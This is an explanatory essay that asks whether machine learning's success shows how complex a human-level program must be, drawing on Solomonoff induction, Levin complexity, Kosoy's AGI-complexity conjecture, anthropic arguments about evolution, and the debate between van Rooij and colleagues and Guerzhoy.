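# Does the success of machine learning show how complex a human-level program must be?

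## Learning without exhaustive search, and the meaning of program complexity

Machine learning makes programs from examples. An engineer writes a procedure that adjusts a very large formula until its outputs fit a body of data. The adjusted formula can then translate a sentence or recognise a face without anyone having written rules for doing so. The procedure tries only a tiny share of the formulas it could have produced, yet the result still predicts well, often on data that wasn't used in training.

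The success of machine learning bears on the older question of how long a program must be to match a human across the range of things humans can do. According to *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (Hoang and Guerraoui, 2018), Alan Turing guessed in 1950 that about 10^9 of the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, were critical for conversation, and he took that number as the fewest bits a program would need to pass for a person in conversation. A billion bits is only 125 megabytes, but there are 2^(10^9) strings of that length, too many for any conceivable computer to go through. In the LessWrong post *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Squark conjectured that programs with human-level intelligence are too complex for any feasible search to find. A commenter replied that learners already build accurate models of data without an exhaustive search,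 so enormous complexity may not be necessary. To judge that reply, we need to know what an exhaustive search would involve and which program's length is in question.

### Induction as a choice among programs

Induction is reasoning from cases already seen to cases not yet seen. Suppose someone has seen the symbols 0 1 0 1 0 1 and must predict the next one. The rule "alternate" fits, and so does "alternate for six places, then write 1 forever". Each rule is a program that prints a sequence. The two programs print the same first six symbols but differ on the seventh, so the data are not enough to choose between them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to the other.

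In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias that covers all programs. Solomonoff induction keeps every program consistent with the data and gives each a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. If "alternate" took 5 bits, the rival rule took 10 bits, and there were no other programs, the weights would be 1/32 and 1/1,024, and the probability of a 0 next would be 32/33, or about 97 per cent. In the general form, programs may themselves give probabilities, and a program's weight then shrinks more the less probable it made the observed symbols.

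This scheme is attractive because it comes with a guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026) proves in one line in *Solomonoff Induction*. The error of each prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next, so a confident correct prediction has almost no error and a fifty-fifty guess has an error of one bit. The average's probability for the whole sequence is a sum, and one term of that sum is 2^−L times the probability that a given program of length L assigned. The sum is at least as large as that term, so taking logarithms shows that the average's total error exceeds the program's by at most L bits, however long the sequence is. If the best rule for some data is a program of 1,000 bits, the ideal learner's total error is at most 1,000 bits more than that program's.

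The longer a program is, the more data and computation it takes to learn. The data requirement is modest. Even for a program of Turing's billion bits, it seems manageable, given that language models train on trillions of words. The computation is harder to manage.

### What exhaustive search costs

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, which requires the predictions of all programs. Some programs never finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine in every case which ones. A computer collecting the predictions therefore could not always distinguish a slow program from one that will never finish.

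Sterkenburg uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that a cleverer design would not help either. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence that it never learns by running the predictor at each step and writing down a symbol to which it gave a probability of no more than one half. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable. No computable predictor can therefore eventually learn every computable sequence, which means that every learner that runs on a real computer will fail to learn some regular patterns.

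Limiting every program to T steps makes the scheme computable. Running all the programs then takes on the order of T × 2^T steps, because a program that reads one bit of its own code per step can use at most T bits before time runs out, there are about 2^T programs of that length, and each may run for all T steps. The total is around ten thousand steps when T is 10 and around 10^32 when T is 100, though a hundred steps is barely enough for some arithmetic. This is exhaustive induction, which means learning by testing all hypotheses up to some size.

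Checking one candidate takes only T steps, but the search is slow because there are so many candidates. Many practical problems likewise have many possible solutions, each quick to check. Computer scientists group them in a class named NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10^16 different trips. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all cases of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that none does. Squark points out that time-limited Solomonoff induction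 would become tractable, under certain assumptions about the accuracy required, for a machine that could solve such problems in a single step.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a method could still be fast on nearly every case that comes up in practice and impractically slow on a few. For example, a delivery firm may be able to find a decent route between actual towns in seconds by using a heuristic, a method that usually gives good answers but doesn't guarantee them in every case. Commenters under Squark's post raised this point. One added that typical difficulty depends on which problems count as typical, and that nobody has a satisfactory account of what the "natural" problems are. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the problem easier either, because for some NP-hard problems, getting within a certain distance of the best answer is also NP-hard.

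### Kolmogorov and Levin complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, with no limit on running time. For example, a string of 01 repeated twenty times has forty symbols, but in a suitably terse language the program "print 01 twenty times" might need 25 bits. For forty symbols generated by coin tosses, there is usually no shorter program than "print the following" with the symbols written out, which might need 50 bits, 40 for the symbols and 10 for the instruction.

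Levin complexity also counts running time. It is the minimum, over all programs that output the object, of program length plus the base-2 logarithm of running time. If both of those programs finish in 64 (2^6) steps, running time adds 6 bits to each, for totals of 31 and 56. Now suppose that a third program, only 20 bits long, prints the coin-toss string after 2^40 steps, roughly a trillion. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is then at most 20 bits. But the third program's total on Levin's measure is 60, which is higher than the plain copying program's 56.

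Search explains the logarithm in Levin complexity. Trying all programs of L bits for T steps each takes about 2^L × T steps, and the logarithm of that product is L plus the logarithm of T. Levin complexity is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search through programs would take to find the object. That is why Squark used it to state the conjecture.

Both measures depend on the programming language. Sterkenburg gives the standard argument that this dependence is limited. Program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, because a program in one can include an interpreter for the other. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and someone who has already seen the coin tosses can design a language in which a single bit prints them. The measures are therefore meaningful only if the language is chosen first. With forty symbols, the choice of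 language can matter more than everything else, though it matters much less for programs of many megabytes in ordinary languages. At any size, there is also no general procedure for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Producing a program proves an upper limit, but it is in general impossible to prove that no shorter program exists.

Program complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given job. Many programs can do the same job while differing in every line, so the shortest may be far shorter than a particular program that does the job.

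### How gradient descent avoids the list

Practical learners such as neural networks find a good program without working through a list of programs. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values, so its first predictions are guesses. To train a language model, a computer feeds in a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, the same score as before. The computer then uses calculus to find the slope for each weight, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope (new weight = old weight − step size × slope), then repeats the process on the next stretch of text. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare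 l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) compares the weights to trillions of knobs, adjusted again and again over trillions of words.

Training a neural network avoids exhaustive search by using the slope of the error with respect to each weight. Testing one setting of the weights therefore shows which way to move all of them, whereas testing one program on a list shows whether that program fits but little about the next. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, but training tests only those along a single path.

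Gradient descent is a heuristic with no general guarantee of finding the best setting, and it can reach only programs that the network's layout can express. Hoang and Guerraoui describe it as an easy rule for exploring a restricted class of models. This restriction is part of the learner's inductive bias, and Putnam's argument implies that some such bias is unavoidable.

Sterkenburg makes a good argument that describing machine learning as a low-compute approximation to Solomonoff induction is nearly empty. For any computable predictor, even a lookup table for the weather in Munich, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal. The important questions are which bias a learner has and what data that bias suits.

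### Learner, training data and trained model

"The program" in a machine learning system can mean either the learner, which is the training procedure and architecture before any data arrive, or the trained model, including its weights. The learner produces the trained model from training data, which have a length of their own.

A learner can be very short. The definition of Solomonoff induction fits on a line, and one commenter under Squark's post estimated that the best general agent would take a few hundred lines of C, though it would run far too slowly to be useful. Turing's 10^9 bits is a guess at the size of the finished program. A short learner does not contradict that guess, because the learner can get the remaining bits from the data.

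However, anyone who has the learner, the data and the random numbers used in training can repeat the training and get the same model, so the trained model's Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed their combined length by more than a small constant. If the learner's code is short and the random numbers come from a short seed, nearly all the complexity of a very complex trained model must come from the data. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of the training time, which is only about 90 bits even for the largest runs.

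Description length accounts for both a model's size and its usefulness. It is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data with the model's help. A text of a million characters might take 8 million bits without a model. A model of 1 million bits that predicts well enough to cut the text to 2 bits a character brings the total to 3 million. A model of 10 million bits that cuts it to 1 bit a character brings the total to 11 million, which is worse than having no model. With ten million characters of similar text, the total is 20 million bits with the large model and 21 million with the small one, so more data can justify a longer program.

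We can estimate how far exhaustive induction would get on the computing budget of a large training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such runs, lists xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, as Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains. Epoch AI warns that its figure rests largely on xAI's often vague public statements, but an error of a factor of two would shift the result by only one bit.

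The budget is slightly under 2^89 operations. Suppose, very generously, that testing one program takes only one operation. The budget then covers all of the about 3.1 × 10^26 strings of up to 87 bits, but not the 6.2 × 10^26 strings of up to 88 bits. The search therefore stops at 87 bits, one bit less than the words "hello world" occupy in a plain text file. If each program gets a million operations instead of one, the limit falls to 67 bits.

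Larger computing budgets barely increase the length of program that exhaustive search can find. In October 2026, The New York Times published a newer estimate, which Internazionale carried in Italian, of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That many operations would add one bit, for a total of 88. Epoch AI finds that the computing power behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, exhaustive induction could find programs one byte longer every three and a half years.

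A trained model with a billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits. That is nearly 200 million times the length at which exhaustive search became infeasible, and the largest models have trillions of weights. Training therefore does not work by enumerating programs of the size it produces. But the stored size is only an upper limit on program complexity, because many settings of the weights behave alike and a much shorter program might do the same job.

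## The case that a general intelligence is too complex a program to find

Exhaustive search can only reach programs of up to about 87 bits, but a cleverer search might go much further. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, argues that no feasible search, however clever, is likely to find a program with general intelligence. Kosoy, who now directs AI research at the organisation ALTER, wrote the post in the 2010s, when one of its readers still doubted that a program would reliably tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs.

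Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people in all kinds of mental work. Kosoy defines it more mathematically, as the ability to solve the average problem efficiently. The average covers all problems that a program can describe and gives more weight to simpler ones, as Solomonoff induction gives more weight to simpler programs.

### From NP-complete problems to intelligent programs

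Kosoy starts from similarities between AGI and the NP-complete problems, which are the NP-hard problems whose solutions are quick to check. An AGI would be as convenient as a fast method for one of these, since its owner could use it on every other problem, and Kosoy suspects that mathematics forbids such "magic wands". She also points to time-limited Solomonoff induction, which needs exponentially growing amounts of computation, and to logical uncertainty, which means having degrees of belief about mathematical statements one hasn't worked out yet, such as whether a particular fifty-digit number is prime. Many researchers expect an AGI to need to reason under logical uncertainty, and this skill is linked to the question of whether problems with quickly checkable solutions are also quick to solve.

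Kosoy admits that these are analogies. They also can't show that general intelligence is impossible, because people have it, presumably without anything in their brains that solves NP-complete problems in a single step. She therefore turns to degrees of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a formula that gives any program an intelligence score. With such a formula, designing an AGI becomes an optimisation problem of finding a program with a high score. Kosoy conjectures that the computation needed for this optimisation grows exponentially with the length of the program, and she guesses that a program's intelligence is related to its Levin complexity.

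If every program of human-level intelligence had a Levin complexity of at least 1,000 bits, a blind search would need around 2^1000 steps to find one. Kosoy also thinks that no other method would do well enough. She offers no proof of this and calls her argument "handwaving".

### Objections to the conjecture

One commenter under *Computation complexity of AGI design* complained that Levin complexity makes running time negligible by counting only its logarithm. Suppose a program has to solve a logic puzzle that takes 2^100 years to solve. The running time adds about 160 bits to the program's Levin complexity, whereas writing the puzzle into the program takes several kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits. The commenter suggested adding the running time itself instead of its logarithm.

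The same commenter found a way to keep the running time out of the measure. Suppose a short program searches for an AGI by brute force and then runs what it finds, and a second program just prints the first. The second program finishes at once, and its output is technically an AGI, though one that will take longer than the age of the universe to start up. Counted this way, an AGI has a tiny Levin complexity. Kosoy replied that her measure of intelligence includes the resources a program uses, so a program with such a long start-up would score badly and wouldn't qualify.

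That reply works, and the logarithm is more defensible than the commenter allowed. Suppose a 500-bit search program finds the code of a fast, fully working AGI in 2^400 steps. The code's Levin complexity is then at most 900 bits, even if the code is a billion bits long, and 400 of those 900 bits come from running time. Levin complexity does count the running time of a slow search when no other way of producing the object has a lower sum of program length and log running time.

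A stronger objection is that high complexity makes an object hard to produce only if few other objects would serve the same purpose. A string of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity near a billion bits, yet a random number generator can produce one in seconds. Kosoy answered that she had meant Levin complexity, but the string has high Levin complexity too. She would also need to show that intelligent programs are rare among programs of their length. If one program in a million were intelligent, a few million random draws would probably find one, but random draws would be hopeless if only one in 2^1000 were.

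Other readers pointed out that nobody needs the most intelligent program of a given length. Heuristics find good answers to many NP-hard optimisation problems, so even a proof that finding the best program is NP-hard would leave open how hard it is to find one that matches a human. Kosoy mostly agreed, though she said such a proof would still make AGI seem less feasible to her. She also conceded that the computation needed might grow exponentially and still be feasible at the human level. She wrote that settling the matter would require a proven relation between intelligence and Levin complexity and an estimate of where humans fall on the scale, neither of which she had.

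The critic also attacked the definition of intelligence. A stream cipher is a short program that stretches a short secret key into a long sequence of random-looking symbols. The output has low Levin complexity, so a measure of intelligence built on Levin complexity counts predicting it as an easy problem that a smart program should solve. But predicting it would mean breaking the cipher, and cryptographers expect no feasible program to do that. The critic suspected that AGI theory had failed to yield practical programs because its definitions count such hard problems as easy. If so, that failure tells us little about how hard it is to match a human. Kosoy replied that problems no program can solve don't affect how programs compare. The critic answered that a program needs impractical resources to guarantee good performance on a set of problems if some of them are intractable. Kosoy said that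 her measure involves no guarantees, and compared it to an exam where every candidate scores zero on an impossible question, which doesn't change the ranking.

The same critic believed that human creativity comes from many heuristics working together, some of which first evolved for other purposes. For example, mathematicians often say they picture a proof, and they may be using a spatial sense that once helped their ancestors leap between branches. Kosoy agreed that creativity depends on such heuristics but saw "no practical way to invent them without copying the answer from the actual brain". Evolution looks like a counterexample to her conjecture, because it produced these heuristics without a brain to copy.

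### Evolution's luck and the two modules

Kosoy explains evolution's success as extraordinary luck. In an infinite universe, even a very improbable event happens somewhere. Observers exist only where evolution has succeeded, so we were bound to find that it had succeeded on our planet, however small its chances were. This is called an observation selection effect.

Evolution would have needed enormous luck. Eric Baum has very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each creature were one random draw, evolution could expect to hit a target of about 100 to 133 bits. Each further bit that had to be right at the same time would halve the odds, so for a target of 1,000 bits the chance would be at best one in 10^261. Baum concluded that evolution must have done something better than brute force. Natural selection normally does, because it can keep a small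 improvement and build on it, so Kosoy's story works only if some part of the mind couldn't be reached through small steps that were each useful.

Luck of this kind should affect when events happen. Suppose that intelligence requires several hard steps, each with an expected waiting time longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete them all, the steps tend to be spread roughly evenly over the available time. The most natural place for a hard step towards intelligence is between chimpanzees and humans, but the timing looks odd. If the step needed a chimp-like brain to build on, and such brains had existed for only about six million years, then it happened almost as soon as it could. Kosoy estimates that Earth will have trees for another 600 million years, and a step that falls at random in a period of 606 million years has about a one per cent chance of falling in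 the first six million.

To remove this coincidence, she divides human intelligence into two modules. The easy module, E, is simple enough for ordinary natural selection to improve. The hard module, H, holds most of the Levin complexity. For a long time, an early version of E worked alongside a crude substitute for H, a heuristic that handled many cases in a narrow range. Then H appeared by luck in a chimp-like ancestor and replaced the substitute. With H in place, natural selection rapidly improved E over the last few million years, producing *Homo sapiens*.

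There would again be a coincidence if H had depended on some other trait that evolved shortly before it. The best candidate Kosoy could think of was hands, which she dates to about 100 million years ago. A step that occurs at a random time in the 700 million years between the first hands and the last trees has a one in seven chance of occurring in the first 100 million, which would not be much of a coincidence.

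So the story fits the dates, but Kosoy designed it to fit them. She doesn't identify H with any structure in the brain or propose a test that would distinguish an animal with H from one without it. She was also much surer that a hard step existed than that it came between chimps and humans. One critic thought it must have come earlier, because programs of the time could play chess and schedule deliveries, which chimps can't, but couldn't move through a jungle or keep track of allies and cheats, which chimps can. Kosoy replied that such programs succeed only at very narrow tasks and fail at creative ones, such as proving theorems. Another reader listed human traits that chimps already show, and she answered that the hard step, if real, lay somewhere beyond the software of the day. Each ability that AI systems have gained since then narrows the range where the step could be.

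Another objection, from a commenter, is that although evolution had to succeed only once, every child's brain develops from a few tens of thousands of genes. Even if that process arose by luck, it is repeatable, so engineers could study and copy it. Kosoy had made a similar forecast, arguing that if no search can find H, the way to greater intelligence is to reverse-engineer the brain. Engineers could improve E in living people, or run a copy of H as software and write a new E around it.

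### Testing the luck hypothesis

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already examined the selection effect in much more detail. They compare the hypothesis that intelligence is non-hard, so that human-level minds evolve on most planets with life, with the hypothesis that it is hard, so that they evolve on one such planet in 10^1000. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, and philosophers disagree about whether the mere existence of observers can favour one hypothesis over the other.

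A coin toss illustrates the disagreement. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a one per cent chance if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you look at your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Seeing the number cancels that advantage and makes the odds even.

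The choice of assumption greatly affects what we can infer from evolution. On the Self-Indication Assumption, planets with people like us would be 10^1000 times as common if intelligence is non-hard, so our existence multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by 10^1000. No realistic evidence could outweigh that, which practically rules out Kosoy's lucky accident. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will distrust so strong a conclusion from so little observation. The same assumption would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave the idea any positive probability to begin with.

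On the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that humans evolved doesn't discriminate between the hypotheses, so we need evidence that the selection effect can't have produced, such as the abilities of other animals. Observers must find that every necessary step happened once among their own ancestors, but it need not have happened in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food without training. If these abilities arose several times, they probably didn't require an extremely improbable event.

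The animal evidence leaves open how hard it was to evolve the first nervous systems and to get from animal to human intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily improbable. No other species has reached the human level, though humans might have prevented that by occupying the niche first. An octopus brain may also use methods that don't extend to human thought, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step from the level of chimps, crows and octopuses to ours, or the worm-like ancestor happened to have a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend. Kosoy's H is an instance of the second possibility.

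The timing of human evolution limits how many hard steps it can have involved. The economist Robin Hanson compares these steps to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. In the attempts that succeed, a lock that takes a million years on average will have taken perhaps 12 to 18 minutes, as will the other difficult locks. The chance of finishing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. Earth took about 4.5 billion of its roughly 5.6 billion habitable years, or 80 per cent, to produce humans. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of the successful planets would have finished that early. If there were fifty, about one in 70,000 would have. Evolution therefore can't plausibly have been lucky at hundreds of points, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the ancestor we share with chimpanzees.

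Kosoy's story requires one recent hard step. The timing doesn't limit how hard that step was, because planets where intelligence evolved would show much the same timing whether the step takes ten billion years on average or 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the argument from evolution to feasible AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats that verdict. But Shulman and Bostrom also accept that, on the Self-Sampling Assumption, the evidence is compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. They have ruled out many versions of the luck hypothesis, but not Kosoy's.

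Even a proof that evolution needed no luck wouldn't show that engineers can repeat its work. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating all the nervous systems in a billion years of evolution would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second for a year. The lower figure is hundreds of billions of times the computation in the largest known training runs. An engineer could skip much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether that would reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

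When a reader recommended the paper, Kosoy called her treatment of selection effects "unforgivably naive". She still rejected both assumptions in favour of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best policy in advance and doesn't revise its probabilities when it learns that it exists. She expected an analysis based on that theory to support her conclusion and hoped to write one. In the post, she had also called for more work on the abstract mathematics of intelligence, and she has since worked on a research programme called the learning-theoretic agenda. A simple theory of intelligence wouldn't refute her old conjecture. Solomonoff induction has a one-line definition, but a practical program that approximates it could still be enormously long.

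### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) claim to have a proof, whereas Kosoy had only a conjecture. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. She has perfect data and may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. They argue that her task is still NP-hard, and that human-level AI is therefore possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

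They call the task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she has time for from a probability distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. She also has a limit, K, on the length of her program. She must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and Ingenia has to do only slightly better. Her method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either. The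 low standard makes the theorem stronger, because anyone who can't meet it can't build a convincing imitation of a person.

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would yield a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. The proof bases the intractability of this problem on Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work on the difficulty of learning programs.

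Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning machine. We could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. If a perfect program exists, the machine will, often enough, produce a program that beats the coin toss by a measurable margin. If no perfect program exists, no program within the size limit can beat the coin toss. We could therefore test the machine's output on fresh examples, and repeat the process a reasonable number of times, to find out which of the two promised cases holds. A fast learning machine would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

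The theorem concerns the time it takes to find a program and sets no minimum on the program's length, so it supports only half of Kosoy's position. The two halves are connected, because an exhaustive search would soon find a very short program. But exhaustive search is already infeasible at a hundred bits, and a program somewhat longer than that could be hard to find without being complex in any ordinary sense.

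### Guerzhoy's reply

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof has a gap. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D is any distribution from which a computer can quickly generate examples. The reduction needs the broader meaning, because the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance needn't resemble anything people do. A machine could therefore learn human behaviour very well and fail completely on those strings.

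The theorem therefore shows that for every fast learner there is some distribution that defeats it. Putnam's argument against a universal predictor had the same form, and Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable from examples. To show that human-like AI is infeasible, one would have to prove that a single distribution, the human one, defeats every fast learner. Guerzhoy compares confusing the two claims to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because its general type is NP-complete, even though some puzzles of that type have a special structure that makes them easy.

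His test case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour, so one could replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet" throughout and prove that this was intractable too. But neural networks learned to do it years ago. To answer the objection that they succeeded by a fluke at something really intractable, Guerzhoy adds the task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The same proof would imply that this is intractable, which is absurd.

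Van Rooij and colleagues defended their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of a real engineer's problem, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and unlimited choice of method. Guerzhoy agrees that this made her problem easier, but answers that they also made it harder by requiring her to cope with distributions that no human would generate. The theorem therefore doesn't give a lower bound, because Ingenia's problem may be harder overall than a real engineer's.

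Convolutional networks, the type that first did well on ImageNet, look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, an inductive bias that suits photographs. Human behaviour also has structure that a learner with a suitable bias could exploit. Records of chess games, for example, obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy says that the neglect of bias is not itself the error in the proof, since the theorem covers learners with every possible bias. But anyone who tries to repair the proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour. He allows that we may never find one that does.

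Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues put some weight on their distributions not being completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from them quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement excludes far too few distributions. A computer can quickly generate the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to work backwards, and no one has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar. Van Rooij and Guest still hold their conclusion. Their list of traps for researchers who use AI to study the mind includes "AI systems cannot scale" among the things readers should realise.

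A more promising repair would start from the fact that people can follow algorithms. If a person can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher, then some human behaviour is as hard to predict as a cipher's output. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because the mind can hold so little at once. With pen and paper they can do more, but they also write down intermediate steps, and seeing those steps makes a learner's task easier. Without the steps and the secret key in the data, the output becomes unpredictable, but another person couldn't predict it either. He adds that if the training data included computer code for the algorithms people follow, learning them would very probably be tractable.

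## The case that successful learning shows no great complexity is needed

Guerzhoy's reply to the Ingenia theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is easy or hard to learn. One reader of *Computation complexity of AGI design* wrote that fairly simple heuristics already do very well on NP-complete problems. The reader also wrote, "Machine learning methods can learn very accurate models of data, without doing Solomonoff induction." The reader therefore saw no reason to think that human abilities "on these tasks" require an enormous amount of complexity.

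Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. Machine learning methods build very accurate models of data.
2. They do so without Solomonoff induction or any other exhaustive search.
3. So a program can model data very accurately without being enormously complex.
4. Human abilities require little more than accurate models of data and good heuristics.
5. So a program can have human abilities without being enormously complex.

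The commenter left claims 3 and 4 unsaid, and both need defending. Skipping exhaustive search doesn't guarantee a simple result, as random number generators show. The other claim extends the argument from modelling data to human abilities. The commenter may not have meant to go that far, since "these tasks" could mean just data modelling and NP-complete problems. But Kosoy's post was about general intelligence, so the comment answers it only if this claim holds.

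Kosoy rejected that claim elsewhere in the thread. She thought a neural network that fires in response to a pattern was merely dividing a space with surfaces of a few restricted shapes. This might explain unconscious processes such as vision, but conscious thought relies on patterns that we can express in language or logic, such as every number in a sequence being prime. In her view, only something like Solomonoff induction could model these patterns. Another reader disagreed and listed statistical methods that, he said, already learned them without it.

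### How short a learner can be

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published microgpt, a program of about 200 lines of Python that trains a small language model and then generates text with it. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, the program is about 64,000 bits long. Turing guessed that a program that could hold a conversation would need a billion bits.

The 200 lines of microgpt leave out most of what goes into a commercial language model. Karpathy's example data are a list of about 32,000 names, and the trained model only invents more names. A large model needs trillions of words of text, which the 200 lines don't include. It also needs code that divides the work among thousands of chips. If plain Python manages ten million arithmetic operations a second, it would take more than a trillion years to do the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4. Companies then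 train their models further, on example answers and people's ratings, to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Microgpt also needs Python to run, and Python is a much longer program.

Much of the code that microgpt leaves out only makes the same calculation faster, so leaving it out doesn't greatly understate how complex the learner is. Leaving out the data matters more, because the data can supply most of a trained model's complexity. Microgpt therefore can't establish that an accurate model of language is simple.

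This point weakens Kosoy's argument more, because that argument concerns how hard an intelligent program is to find. Levin complexity counts every bit of training data that a program needs to produce the trained model. But engineers have to find only the learner, because people have already written the text. Even microgpt, at 64,000 bits, is far beyond the 87 bits that exhaustive search could cover, yet researchers found its methods by reasoning and experiment. If a learner of about that length could reach human-level ability from existing data, the complexity of the trained model would not be an obstacle to building it.

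### One learning rule for many kinds of data

A short learning program would be less impressive if every ability needed a different one. Michael Nielsen addressed this problem in his 2015 *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He counts a computer as intelligent only if it matches or exceeds human thinking, and he asks whether a simple set of principles could explain such intelligence.

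Many people feel that human thought is too varied to have a simple explanation. Nielsen replies that the sky once looked that way too, since stars move in a stately way and comets don't. In the 16th century, only a "foolish optimist" would have expected one simple theory to cover both, but Newton's theory of gravity later explained both, and the tides too. Such cases are a good reason not to infer complexity from appearances, but they are weak evidence that intelligence is simple, because Nielsen picked famous successes and didn't count the phenomena that stayed complicated.

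His experimental evidence comes from ferrets. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported in *Nature* that it had rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. In the visual cortex, small columns of nerve cells each respond to stimuli from a particular direction, and the columns form an orderly map. Similar columns and a less orderly map began to appear in the ferrets' auditory cortex. Sur's team also trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights flashing from different directions, and the results suggested that the animals could see, at least crudely, with their auditory cortex.

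Nielsen finds this astonishing but gives it limited weight, because the tests covered only very gross aspects of vision. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell draws the much stronger conclusion that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data. He suggests that crude surgery may explain why the rewired cortex worked less well than normal visual cortex. That is possible, but the deficit could also mean that visual cortex has some innate structure suited to sight.

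Cannell also cites evidence from blind people. Some find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and a 2011 brain-imaging study found that they process the echoes mainly in cortex that sighted people use for vision. Researchers have also built a device that gives blind people a primitive form of vision through the tongue. Evolution can't have prepared the brain for that device, so users must have learned to interpret its signals.

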